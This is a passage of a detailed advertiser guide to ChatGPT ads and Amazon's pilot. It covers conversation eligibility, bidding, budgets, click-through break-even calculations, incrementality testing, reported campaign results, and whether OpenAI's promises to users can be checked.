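Suppose the Cancún ad has passed review and could be shown by OpenAI's system in conversations about a beach trip, a bereavement, a casino hotel and a visa dispute. Small differences in what the person writes can change whether the ad appears. The "judgment" rows are informed guesses, because OpenAI does not publish its decisions about individual conversations.

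| What the person writes | Is the conversation open to ads? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it warm in January for a family with two children? | Yes | Policy |
| A long account of grief after a parent's death, then a wish to get away | No | Policy |
| A request for a quiet trip, with one mention of a parent's death last month | Probably not | Judgment |
| Which casino hotel in Las Vegas has the best pool? | Probably | Judgment |
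| Which casino hotel has the best blackjack odds? | No | Policy |
| How do I appeal the refusal of my tourist visa? | Possibly | Judgment |
| I overstayed my visa and face deportation tomorrow | No | Policy |

OpenAI had conversations like the family's beach trip in mind from the start. Its early mock-ups included an ad for lodging in a chat about visiting Santa Fe, according to Skift's *OpenAI Launches Ads Pilot for ChatGPT, Travel Expected to Participate*. But the policy only determines that an ad may appear, not which one, so the Cancún ad could still lose to one for Florida.

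The single mention of a parent's death is a harder case. It is brief, which favors showing an ad, but it is also recent, and the death may be the reason for the trip. An ad for a cheerful family resort could seem cruel, and the advertiser loses little if no ad appears, so the system should leave it out. OpenAI's placement rules focus on the current conversation, while personalization can draw on earlier ones. OpenAI has not explained what happens if the person describes the death and then starts a new conversation about beaches the next day.

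A casino resort's ad and the conversation where it would appear must each meet the policy. The resort can advertise its rooms as long as gambling is not the focus, but the policy excludes ads from conversations about gambling. A question about the pool is mainly about a hotel, but if the person then asks about the poker room, the conversation becomes less suitable for the ad.

Before April, OpenAI would have excluded the visa appeal as a request for legal advice. Now it could be eligible for ads unless the person is in urgent legal trouble or the conversation turns to the politics of immigration. The Cancún ad would probably be a poor choice anyway, because a person without a visa may not be able to travel. An ad for a licensed immigration lawyer would fit better, and OpenAI accepts such ads in the US.

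Advertisers will struggle to find mistakes in these judgments because their reports contain totals instead of conversations. They may learn of a bad placement only when a user complains or posts a screenshot. Under the standard terms, an advertiser can then complain to OpenAI, which decides whether to offer a credit or a replacement ad.

### Why an ad may not run

An ad may get no impressions because it failed review or for a simpler reason. The table shows where each problem appears in OpenAI's tools.

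| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The ad or landing page breaks a policy | The review status is "rejected" | Edit the ad or page and submit it again |
| OpenAI has not finished the review | The status is "in review" | Wait; most reviews take minutes |
| OpenAI has not verified the account | A banner appears in Ads Manager | Complete the verification |
| OpenAI's software can't open the landing page | The ad can't run, or a running campaign stops | Ask the web team to remove the block |
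| The ad, its ad group or its campaign is paused | One of the three is not active | Activate all three |
| The budget is used up or the end date has passed | Delivery stops | Check the campaign's settings |
| The payment method has failed | There is an error in the billing section | Update the payment details |
| A product feed contains errors | The upload history lists rejected rows | Correct the rows and upload the file again |
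| Products have expired or don't match the filters | The product count is low or zero | Refresh the feed or loosen the filters |
| The ad is a weak match or the bid is low | The ad is approved but gets few impressions | Improve the ad and hints before raising the bid |

According to OpenAI, Ads Manager labels an ad that can't run as "Not serving", and users can hover over the label for details. It is harder to diagnose an ad that suits few conversations, because nothing is technically wrong with it. Ads Manager may warn that a bid is too low, but OpenAI has not described a similar warning for this problem.

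Advertisers in Amazon's pilot may not see these messages, because Amazon's staff run the campaigns and the published reports cover only results. If a campaign gets few impressions, the advertiser should ask Amazon for each ad's review status and the reason for any "Not serving" label. A higher bid would not help an ad that OpenAI has rejected.

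## Setting a bid and a budget

Once an ad passes review, the advertiser decides what to pay for and how much to offer. Amazon's pilot has CPM and CPC pricing. OpenAI's Ads Manager has a third option, which aims ads at people who seem likely to buy or book but still charges for clicks or impressions.

### Who pays when nobody clicks

A low click-through rate hurts the advertiser under CPM pricing and OpenAI under CPC pricing. At $3 per click, OpenAI earns $30 from a thousand impressions if they bring ten clicks, but $15 if they bring five.

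Under cost-per-click (CPC) pricing, OpenAI is paid when someone clicks an ad, so it has a reason to match ads to people who will click. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads business, made this argument in AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI's New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth*. OpenAI also considers expected outcomes when it selects ads, so it will probably give less space to an ad that few people click. A travel company with a dull ad would spend little, but it would also miss potential customers during the booking season.

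The choice also affects the goal OpenAI's system optimizes for, which is exposure in CPM campaigns and visits to the advertiser's website in CPC campaigns, according to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*. CPM makes more sense for a company that mainly wants people to see its name, such as an airline announcing a new route.

OpenAI added the third option, conversion-optimized bidding, in July, according to MarTech's *ChatGPT Ads adds conversion bidding and stronger measurement*. The advertiser picks one kind of conversion, such as a booking, and can set a *bid cap*, the most it will bid for one. OpenAI's system then estimates how likely a conversion is and bids accordingly. If the cap is $100 and the system estimates three bookings per hundred clicks, it would bid $3 for a click in the simplest version of the calculation.

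If that estimate is wrong, the advertiser still pays for the clicks. For example, 200 clicks at $3 each cost $600. If they bring only two bookings, each booking costs $300, three times the cap. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* does not recommend an amount and states that the cap is not a guaranteed price.

The published terms of Amazon's pilot don't include an option for advertisers to agree to a price per result in advance. The cost per result in the pilot's reports is an average calculated afterwards.

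### What a bid does

A bid is a maximum, and the advertiser often pays less. OpenAI uses a second-price auction weighted by relevance, according to Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*. In a plain second-price auction, the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid, so an advertiser that bids $5 against a rival's $3.50 pays about $3.50. Lowering the bid to $4 would not make that click cheaper, but the advertiser would lose the next auction if the rival bid $4.50. It makes sense to bid about what a click is worth to the advertiser.

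Relevance makes it harder to choose a bid, because a rival with a more relevant ad may win with a lower bid or raise the price the winner pays. Advertisers can see what they paid, but not the competing bids or how OpenAI judged the relevance of their ads.

Some advertisers don't set a bid. In August, OpenAI made automatic bidding the default for eligible new ad groups, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (2026). This setting, called Maximize results, is designed to get as many clicks or conversions as the budget will buy, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee a particular cost per click in its *Maximize Results Bid Strategy*. A company that can't afford more than $4 a click should choose "Manual: Max bid" instead. In Amazon's pilot, it should ask Amazon's staff which setting they use.

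### Prices since February

OpenAI charged $60 per thousand impressions when it began testing ads in February 2026. Rijo reports that some advertisers were paying $25 by mid-April. The minimum commitment fell from $200,000 or more to $50,000 over the same period, so the smallest purchase shrank from about 3.3 million impressions to 2 million.

In April, an early version of Ads Manager showed some advertisers bids of $3 to $5 per click, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Now Offer CPC Bidding Between $3 And $5* (2026). OpenAI publicly announced cost-per-click (CPC) bidding on May 5. In November, it still recommended a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

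That range is a suggested starting point, and OpenAI has not published an average price. Over the summer, MarTech's *A 7-step guide to running ads on ChatGPT* reported average CPCs of $2 to $5. It also reported that Ads Manager showed a warning about poor delivery whenever the maximum bid was below $3, apparently regardless of the actual competition. A bid of $2.50 might therefore win some auctions despite the warning.

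The prices individual advertisers have published vary much more. Search Engine Journal collected several in September:

| Advertiser or source | Amount spent | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Common Thread Collective, for an online shop with high-value orders | $9,620 | $4.41 per click |
| Synter, all countries | $4,429 | $9.89 per click |
| Synter, US only | Part of the above | $10.62 per click |
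| Hostinger, a web-hosting company | Nearly $70,000 | CPM above $65 |

The largest publicly known account paid only $1.72 per click, according to an October working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that Rijo (2026) describes in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. Advertisers chose whether to publish these figures, so they are weak evidence of the typical price. They do show that an advertiser can't count on the $25 CPM from April. Ads Manager reports an average CPM even for campaigns billed by the click, so Hostinger's figure may be an average rather than a price it agreed to. Nobody has published prices from Amazon's pilot.

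### The break-even click-through rate

An advertiser offered both kinds of pricing can calculate the click-through rate at which they cost the same. Rearranging the equation that connects CPM, CPC and click-through rate gives:

break-even click-through rate = CPM / (1,000 × CPC)

With a $25 CPM and a $3 click, paying for impressions costs the same as paying per click when the ad's click-through rate is 25 / 3,000, or 0.83%. Paying for impressions is cheaper if the rate is higher than that; otherwise, paying per click is.

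| CPM | $3 per click | $4 per click | $5 per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.83% | 0.63% | 0.50% |
| $40 | 1.33% | 1.00% | 0.80% |
| $60 | 2.00% | 1.50% | 1.20% |

The broadest recent measurement, by the research companies Graphite and Similarweb, is a US click-through rate of 0.73%. It covers all advertisers up to September 16, 2026, according to Lapis' *What Is a Good Conversion Rate for ChatGPT Ads in 2026?* (2026). In May, Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026) reported earlier Similarweb figures of 0.68% overall, 1% for the top quarter and 1.57% for the best brands. Those figures probably come from the panel described in jc-aiwiki's *Similarweb Ads in AI Insights*, which Similarweb observed from March 30 to April 13.

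Two campaigns had rates slightly above average. Common Thread Collective's campaign had a rate of 0.94%. A client of the search-data company Adthena had a rate of 0.91% in March, compared with a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search ads in the same sector, according to Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’*.

At a click-through rate of 0.73%, a $25 CPM works out to $3.42 per click, which is worse than paying $3 per click but better than paying $4. At a $60 CPM, each click would cost $8.22. Matching a $3 click at that CPM would take a 2% click-through rate, which even the best brands in Similarweb's data don't reach. An advertiser that mainly wants website visits should therefore pay by the click unless it can get a CPM close to $25 or knows that its ads get clicked unusually often.

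The comparison should use the prices the advertiser expects to pay, which may be lower than its maximum bids. It may also make CPM look slightly better than it is, because OpenAI aims CPM campaigns at exposure, so the same ad could have a lower click-through rate in a CPM campaign.

A small test may not show whether the click rate is above or below the 0.83% break-even point. At a $25 CPM, 10,000 impressions cost $250 and would bring about 73 clicks at the average rate, but chance alone could easily move the measured rate anywhere between 0.56% and 0.90%. With 40,000 impressions, which would cost $1,000, the range would narrow to about 0.64% to 0.82%.

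### What $50,000 buys

Take an invented campaign in which a travel company gives Amazon $50,000 in total, Amazon charges a management fee of 10% of the media cost, and each click costs $4. The company can calculate its clicks as follows:

clicks = total budget / ((1 + fee rate) × CPC)

The media budget is $50,000 / 1.10, or about $45,455, which buys about 11,364 clicks. The table shows how this changes with the fee and the click price.

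| Price per click | No fee | 10% fee | 20% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 16,667 | 15,152 | 13,889 |
| $4 | 12,500 | 11,364 | 10,417 |
| $5 | 10,000 | 9,091 | 8,333 |
| $10 | 5,000 | 4,545 | 4,167 |

The price per click matters more than the fee here. At $4 per click, the company gets 2,083 fewer clicks if the fee rises from nothing to 20%. At a 10% fee, it gets 2,273 fewer if the price rises from $4 to $5. If Amazon's staff could bring the average price down from $4 to about $3.64, the savings would cover their 10% fee. The company should ask for the average price per click each week, because a good price in the first week may not last.

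If the company paid a $25 CPM instead, the same media budget would buy about 1.8 million impressions and, at the average click-through rate, about 13,270 clicks. At a $60 CPM, it would buy about 5,530 clicks. These estimates don't cover how many of the clicks would lead to bookings.

### When spending runs ahead or behind

In Ads Manager, an advertiser can set a total campaign budget or a daily budget. The total is a firm limit on media spending. OpenAI introduced daily budgets in May as fixed caps, but PPC Land's *ChatGPT ad budgets lose fixed daily caps* (2026) reports that OpenAI turned them into averages about nine weeks later. A campaign can now spend up to twice its daily budget in one day, but no more than seven times that budget from Sunday through Saturday, according to OpenAI's *Daily budgets*. The minimum daily budget in the US is $25.

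If the travel company spread its $45,455 evenly over ten weeks, its daily budget would be about $649. It might then spend nearly $1,300 on a busy Monday, which would be normal. If it spent that much on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and $649 on Wednesday, the campaign would have nothing left until the next Sunday. Ads Manager might still mark it as active, so the company should check the week's spending before it rewrites the ad or raises the bid. A company that needs a strict limit should choose a total budget, because it can't switch back after changing to a daily one.

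Reporting delays can hide overspending. Impressions and clicks usually update about every 15 minutes, but spending takes seven or eight hours to appear, according to OpenAI's *Measure Results*. At lunchtime, Amazon might see 80 clicks and $0 spent when, at $4 a click, it already owes about $320. Multiplying new clicks by the recent average cost per click gives a better estimate of spending than the spending column does. It is also best to wait for complete figures before judging a new bid.

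Ads can continue to appear for up to 24 hours after an advertiser pauses a campaign, and the advertiser has to pay for them, according to OpenAI's *Billing & Payment*. If an offer ends on Friday night, the company should pause its ads on Thursday. Advertisers who pay by card may notice repeated charges of the same amount, such as $25. These can be legitimate, because OpenAI charges the card each time the unpaid balance reaches a set threshold. The threshold does not limit total spending.

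Ads underdelivered early in the test, and some advertisers had used less than a tenth of their $250,000 commitments, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT ad delivery struggles are testing advertiser patience*. OpenAI still does not promise to spend the full budget. Advertisers can avoid one cause of underspending by setting an end date. Without one, the system spreads a total budget over 60 days, according to OpenAI's *Budget pacing*, so a three-week sale could end with roughly two-thirds of its budget unspent.

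The numbers from the first full week can help identify other causes. The invented campaign needs about 1,136 clicks a week, which would take about 156,000 impressions at the average click-through rate. If it gets only 15,000 impressions and nothing is wrong with the ad's status or dates, the company should improve its ads and context hints before it tries a higher maximum bid.

If the campaign gets all 156,000 impressions but only 300 clicks, the ad needs work, and a higher bid would probably just buy more impressions that people ignore. Hostinger found that ads about specific uses of its product did better than broad messages, so the advertiser might promote a direct flight from Minneapolis instead of "winter sun." If the campaign gets plenty of clicks but they cost $8 each, the advertiser should lower its maximum bid and accept that the ad may appear less often.

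OpenAI says budget requirements can vary for accounts managed by partners. Before a campaign in Amazon's pilot starts, the advertiser should agree with Amazon on a maximum price per click and who will check spending on weekends.

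## Measuring whether the ads work

The reports in Amazon's pilot show how many impressions and clicks an advertiser got and what they cost. To judge whether the ads are worth it, the advertiser also needs to know how many clicks led to bookings and how many of those customers would have booked anyway.

The reports also include a cost per result, but Amazon hasn't defined "result." The figure would help if a result meant a booking, but if it just means a click, the figure is the same as the CPC. It is best to find out which it is before the campaign starts, because an advertiser can't go back and record bookings it didn't track.

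### What direct buyers can measure

The simplest tool is a tagged link, which has a label such as "source=chatgpt" added to the end of the web address. The advertiser's own analytics software records the label when someone follows the link. A travel company could probably use tagged links in Amazon's pilot too, since this method requires no data from OpenAI.

Direct buyers can also install OpenAI's *pixel*, a piece of code that notifies OpenAI when a visitor takes an action on the advertiser's website, such as booking a trip. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, when someone clicks an ad, OpenAI adds a reference code to the landing page's address. The pixel saves this code in a cookie and sends it to OpenAI when the visitor books, so OpenAI can match the booking to the click. The match can fail if the website drops the reference code while redirecting the visitor, or if the visitor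 refuses cookies.

With the *Conversions API*, the advertiser's server reports the booking directly to OpenAI's server, so the report depends less on the visitor's browser. A company that uses both methods should give both reports of a booking the same ID, or OpenAI may count the booking twice.

If the click code is missing, OpenAI can try to match customers by contact details, such as email addresses, which the pixel scrambles before sending. OpenAI may also estimate some conversions from patterns in the ones it observed and include the estimates in the total. An advertiser should therefore compare the total in Ads Manager with its own booking records.

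Outside measurement companies can add data from other sources. OpenAI says LiveRamp, for example, can send it records of in-store purchases. Marketing Dive's article about the pilot describes LiveRamp as a partner of ChatGPT Ads in general, so pilot advertisers may not be able to use it.

None of these tools shows what people were asking when they saw the ad. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI's system matches ads to queries it writes itself, which advertisers can't see. A company could learn that its Cancún ad led to 20 bookings without knowing whether those customers had asked about beaches or cheap flights.

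Even click counts can differ between OpenAI and an advertiser's own analytics. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* describes a campaign by Cleverly, an agency that finds business customers for its clients, for which OpenAI reported 57 clicks and Google Analytics recorded fewer than 20 visits. Analytics can miss people who close a page before it loads or refuse tracking. It can also overcount, because OpenAI's automated ad reviewers may open tagged links and be counted as visitors from the ad, though OpenAI doesn't charge for those visits.

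It is normal for some ad clicks not to become website visits. In OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*, a case study meant to promote the ads, more than 70% of clicks became visits. At 70%, a campaign with 11,364 clicks would bring about 7,955 visits, and a conversion rate of 2% per click would be 2.9% per visit. A comparison between ChatGPT and another channel therefore needs to use the same measure for both.

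### Linking ads to purchases on Amazon

Neither company has said whether Amazon connects ChatGPT ads to its own sales records. Rijo described attribution as unsettled when the pilot began.

If an ad led to a product page in Amazon's store, Amazon could in principle recognize the click and see whether the visitor bought the product. Amazon would find it much harder to identify someone who saw the ad, didn't click and bought the product on Amazon a week later, because OpenAI would have to share who saw the ad, and the published reports contain only totals.

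If Amazon does count purchases in its store, the brand should ask how long after a click they still qualify.

### Attribution and incrementality

OpenAI attributes a conversion to an ad if it happens within the *attribution window*, a set period after a click on the ad. *Incrementality* is the share of conversions that would not have happened without the ad.

Counting only conversions that follow a click misses some of an ad's effect. Suppose a woman sees the Cancún ad on her phone and doesn't click. A week later she searches Google for the travel company's name and books. Google may get the credit, although the ChatGPT ad gave her the idea.

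Hila Gil-Dotan, chief marketing officer of Natural Intelligence, which runs the comparison site BestMoney, told Constantin that this happens often (*ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*, 2026). The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, has also warned that companies may invest in the wrong channel when their reports label AI-influenced sales as search or direct traffic.

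Attributed sales can also exaggerate an ad's effect. A family that books with the same company every January might click its ad because that is the quickest way to the website. OpenAI would then credit the ad with a booking the family would have made anyway. Bidding for conversions could make this worse, because it aims ads at the people most likely to book, including those who have already decided to.

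In the invented $50,000 campaign, suppose 2% of the 11,364 clicks lead to bookings. That is about 227 bookings at $220 each. If a control group shows that 40% of these customers would have booked anyway, only about 136 bookings are incremental, and each one costs $367:

cost per incremental booking = cost per attributed booking / incremental share

If the company makes $300 on an average booking before advertising costs, the campaign appears to earn about $18,000 but actually loses about $9,000. At least 73% of the attributed bookings would have to be incremental for the campaign to break even.

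### Running a test with a control group

The most practical test is to run the ads in some places and not in others. Advertisers have been able to target locations since May, according to BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue*, and to exclude them since July, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Geo Exclusions, and Bulk API to ChatGPT Ads*. BlueAlpha sells measurement services, so it has an interest in recommending such tests, but the reasoning is sound.

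The travel company would choose two groups of cities where bookings have risen and fallen together in previous years. It would run the ChatGPT ads in one group and keep everything else, such as prices and TV ads, the same in both. Then it would compare total bookings in the two groups, including those made by phone or after a Google search. The total would include the booking from the woman who never clicked the ad. The loyal family's booking wouldn't be attributed to the ad, because similar families in the cities without the ads book too.

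Suppose the cities with ads and the cities without them each normally produce 1,000 bookings over the ten weeks. If the cities with ads produce 1,136 and the others 1,000, the best estimate is that the ads produced 136 extra bookings. If one group normally produces more bookings, the company has to adjust for that first. Comparing raw sales is a common mistake, according to *Incrementality Testing* by SegmentStream, another measurement vendor. SegmentStream compares the test regions with a weighted mix of regions that matched them before the campaign.

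Because bookings vary by chance, the true number of extra bookings could still be anywhere from about 46 to 226, which means a cost of $221 to $1,087 each. If a larger company normally got 10,000 bookings from each group, 136 extra ones would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. It would do better to spend the whole budget in a few smaller cities, where the same number of extra bookings would stand out.

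Advertisers may soon get more help measuring whether their ads work. In October, OpenAI was exploring geographic experiments with the measurement companies Haus, Measured and WorkMagic, Sina Finance (2026) reported. In Amazon's pilot, such a test depends on whether Amazon's staff can limit a campaign to certain places.

### When a clean control group isn't possible

Randomly choosing which people see the ads would be a better test than choosing by city. Postie, an advertising vendor, recommends withholding ads from a random 10 to 20% of the eligible audience. An advertiser can't do this on its own across all ChatGPT users, because OpenAI's system chooses who sees each ad.

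Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't would also be a mistake, because OpenAI's system tends to show the Cancún ad to people who are already asking about beaches. They would book more often even if the ad did nothing.

A company with a long customer list could run a partial test by randomly choosing half of its past customers and using OpenAI's exclusion tool to keep the ads away from them. If the other half books more, the ads probably helped. But OpenAI won't recognize everyone on the list, and many of the people it does recognize will never see an ad, so a small difference would be easy to miss. The test also doesn't measure how the ads affect new customers.

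An advertiser can also run the ads for two weeks, pause them for two, and repeat. Several rounds are better than one, since a single pause might coincide with a snowstorm or a rival's sale. This method works best for things people buy quickly. Someone who sees a vacation ad while the ads are running may book during a pause, making the ads look less effective than they are.

The company could also advertise Cancún but not Punta Cana, if the two usually sell at a similar rate. But the ad might persuade people who would have gone to Punta Cana to choose Cancún instead. Cancún's bookings would then rise while the company's total stayed the same, so the company should check its total bookings as well as Cancún's.

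If none of these is practical, the company can ask customers at checkout how they heard about the offer and cautiously assume that only some of the attributed bookings were incremental. For example, if half were, each incremental booking would cost $440, and the company could decide whether the campaign is worth running at that price.

### What advertisers have reported

The first complaints were about missing data. In March 2026, Perloff's *OpenAI’s First Advertisers Can’t Prove ChatGPT Ads Work* reported that executives at two agencies could not yet show any measurable business outcome for their clients. Feedback improved after OpenAI added its measurement tools in May. In June, AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026) quoted praise for the tools, although agencies have an incentive to praise them because they earn money by running these campaigns.

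Complaints about the results came as the data improved. In August, MediaPost collected several complaints from agencies, and Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) described a campaign by the New York agency GrowthLine. The software company SE Ranking and the agency Workshop Digital tested the ads for their own businesses and published the results in SE Ranking's *How to advertise on ChatGPT* and Workshop Digital's *ChatGPT Ads*.

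| Advertiser | Size of the test | Clicks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice OMG, a Canadian agency | $415 over two weeks in June | 60 | No buyers |
| Cleverly | Not disclosed | 57 | No conversions |
| GrowthLine, for client work | About $2,550 | 314 | One lead |
| Workshop Digital | About 69,000 impressions | About 700 | No qualified leads |
| SE Ranking | More than 97,000 impressions over two weeks | 1,263 | Very few sign-ups |

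The two smallest tests provide almost no evidence. If 2% of clicks normally led to a sale, an advertiser with 60 clicks would still have about a 30% chance of making no sales. GrowthLine's result is stronger evidence. At a 2% rate, GrowthLine would have expected about six leads, and the chance of getting one or none would be about 1%.

SE Ranking and Workshop Digital were looking for business customers, who may be unusually hard to reach through ChatGPT ads because its more expensive plans don't have them. SE Ranking suspected this was part of its problem, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. A family looking for a beach holiday is more likely to use the free version. Both companies also have a commercial reason to publish failed tests, because a frank account can attract clients who want advice.

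The reported successes come mostly from companies that sell the ads or measure them. OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook* reports that more than 10% of clicks on ads for Jotform, which makes online forms, led to sign-ups. Each sign-up cost about 30% less than one from paid search. Jotform had made more than 100 changes to its campaigns since April, and in some campaigns better landing pages alone multiplied the sign-up rate by 2.5. The case study is useful, but OpenAI chose which customer to feature, and signing up for a form builder is a much smaller step than paying for a vacation.

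DoubleVerify, a measurement company, announced that Weight Watchers' cost per new customer from ChatGPT ads was 15.3% below a benchmark. In *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, Rijo (2026) questioned whether the methods behind early results like this would be disclosed. Without the underlying costs, another advertiser can't tell whether 15.3% is a saving of $2 or $50 per customer. INCRMNTAL, which sells incrementality measurement and works with OpenAI, has announced what it calls the first proof that the ads work.

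Natural Intelligence gave a more modest figure in November, when Gil-Dotan said ChatGPT ads already produced more than 1% of the company's finance conversions. The company is an advertiser and doesn't sell OpenAI's ads, and 1% is notable for a channel less than a year old. But the figure is a share of attributed conversions, so it doesn't show what those conversions cost or how many would have happened without the ads.

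### The independent study

The best public evidence is Kaiser and Schulze's October working paper. The market-research company Grips Intelligence gave them free access to sales records from online shops' Google Analytics accounts. Rijo reports that in US traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad.

The main reason was that a smaller share of visitors bought anything. Only 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT ads led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% for Google search ads, according to *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026). Of the 102 advertisers in this part of the study, 82% recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. Many of them may have run only small tests, so this figure may make the ads look worse than they were. At a 0.37% conversion rate, a shop with 100 visits would have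 about a 69% chance of making no sales.

Kaiser and Schulze calculated that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return from Google search ads. At that price, with sales of $0.89 per visit, a shop would get about $3.42 in sales for each dollar spent on ads. At $1.72 per click, which the largest publicly known account paid, it would get 52 cents in sales per dollar and would still have to pay for the goods.

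The comparison measures the revenue attributed to ads, not the revenue the ads added. Google's figure may be too high because some people click an ad after searching for a shop by name, and many of them would have bought anyway. ChatGPT's may be too low if people see an ad while comparing options and later reach the shop by another route. The study did use the European Union, which had no ads yet, as a control group, but to measure unpaid visits from ChatGPT rather than added revenue. It estimated that shops received 6 to 8% fewer of these visits after the ads arrived.

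The data end on August 22, nineteen days before Amazon's pilot began and about a month after OpenAI introduced bidding for conversions. Results may have improved since then, but the conversion rate would have to rise more than fivefold to reach the 2% assumed in the invented campaign. At 0.37%, the campaign's 11,364 clicks would bring about 42 bookings at an ad cost of $1,189 each, even if the ads caused every one. Vacations sell differently from shop goods, so this isn't a forecast, but a travel company should measure its own conversion rate before it commits $50,000.

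### Adobe's Prime Day finding

Data from Prime Day 2026, Amazon's annual sale, is much more encouraging. Visitors who reached US retail sites from an AI chatbot were 40% more likely to buy than those who came from search, email or social media, according to Adobe Analytics data that Gmelch (2026) cites. In September, Adobe found that visitors from AI services had a 90% higher conversion rate than other visitors, von Hoffman reports.

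These figures cover visits from AI services in general, so they don't measure how well ads work. Someone who follows a link in ChatGPT's answer has often just read why the product suits them, while someone who clicks an ad below the answer may only be curious. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, unpaid visits from ChatGPT converted at 2.21% before the ads began, six times the rate for paid visits.

An advertiser who ignored this difference could greatly overestimate the conversion rate for ChatGPT ads. Increasing the 1.17% rate for Google search ads by Adobe's 40% would give about 1.6%, more than four times the rate the study found.

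Researchers don't agree about the unpaid visits either. An earlier study found they converted worse than visits from Google search, according to the University of Hamburg's *ChatGPT redirects to e-commerce websites*. The study covered 973 shops from August 2024 to July 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT, LLM referrals convert worse than Google Search*. The conversion rate was rising during that period, so Adobe's later figures may partly reflect further improvement. Adobe and the earlier study also looked at different shops and made different comparisons. Adobe sells marketing software, and Gmelch works for Lengow, which helps shops prepare product data for AI services, so both companies benefit if retailers take this traffic seriously.

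### Autumn and holiday results

The pilot began just before the busiest shopping season, but early holiday data help little in judging it. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) describes a report that counted ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI answers across five shopping categories but didn't measure sales.

Neither Amazon nor Delta Vacations had announced any results from the pilot by early December. Winter vacations can take weeks to book, so even a company that started in September might not have a reliable count of its January customers yet.

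## Checking what ChatGPT's users are promised

OpenAI promises ChatGPT's users that ads don't influence answers, that ads are labeled and separate from answers, that advertisers don't see conversations, and that users can limit personalization or avoid ads altogether. Anyone can check the labels and some of the settings by using ChatGPT. The other promises depend largely on systems only OpenAI can inspect.

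### Whether ads influence answers

OpenAI's FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes an ad system that runs separately from the model that writes the answers and doesn't let advertisers shape, rank or alter them. According to Asad Awan in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, the model has no information about whether an ad is present. To discuss an ad, a user has to select "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu, which shares the ad with the model.

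If this is accurate, the Cancún ad can't affect the answer above it. But as Zoltan (2026) points out in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, nobody outside OpenAI can verify the separation. An outsider could ask the same travel question hundreds of times, from accounts with and without ads, and count how often the answers recommend advertisers. A large difference would be suspicious, although it could also arise because the accounts were using different models. If the model favored advertisers for everyone, including paying subscribers, this test would miss it.

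Asking ChatGPT doesn't help. When a reporter asked it in February why no ads were appearing, it replied that they ran only on mobile devices. OpenAI said this was false, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. If the model really has no access to the ads, its answers about them can only be guesses.

OpenAI considered connecting ads and answers more closely. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's models might favor sponsored content, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025). For example, a question about mascara might bring up an ad for Sephora, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses*. The ads OpenAI launched two months later appeared below the answers instead, so the report is evidence only of what the company discussed.

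### How ads could influence ChatGPT indirectly

Ad revenue could also change ChatGPT without changing any particular answer. OpenAI might favor longer conversations or put more work into topics that attract advertisers. For instance, even if every travel answer stayed honest, OpenAI could improve travel planning before support for grieving people because it shows ads in conversations about travel but not in those about grief.

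Anthropic, which makes the competing chatbot Claude, raised a similar concern in February when it pledged to keep Claude free of ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers reward a company for keeping people in the chat, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects advertising to expand once a company depends on the revenue.

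Anthropic promoted its pledge to keep Claude ad-free with a Super Bowl commercial aimed at ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the campaign dishonest and said OpenAI would "obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". In a statement quoted in Communicate Online's *Anthropic Rejects Ads in Claude, Takes Aim at ChatGPT*, Altman also argued that ads pay for access, saying that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States.

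That reply deals with ads inside answers, but not with the incentive to keep people chatting. OpenAI responds to the second concern by promising not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. Outsiders can't check whether it keeps that promise, because they can't see the targets it sets for its product teams. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it makes money from subscriptions and business contracts and competes with OpenAI for both.

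Anthropic's prediction that advertising would expand has partly come true. TechInformed reported that when the test began, OpenAI showed no ads to logged-out users or after ChatGPT generated an image, and excluded health and finance advertisers. By autumn it was showing ads to some logged-out users, testing them during image generation, and accepting some health and financial advertisers. OpenAI had said from the start that it planned to expand, and it has kept its promise of answer independence in place.

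Moving ads into the answers would be a more serious change. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places ChatGPT's separate ad blocks at the obvious end of a spectrum and sponsored links among an answer's cited sources further along. Users could see that change for themselves, unlike a change in what OpenAI rewards its teams for.

### Whether people notice the labels

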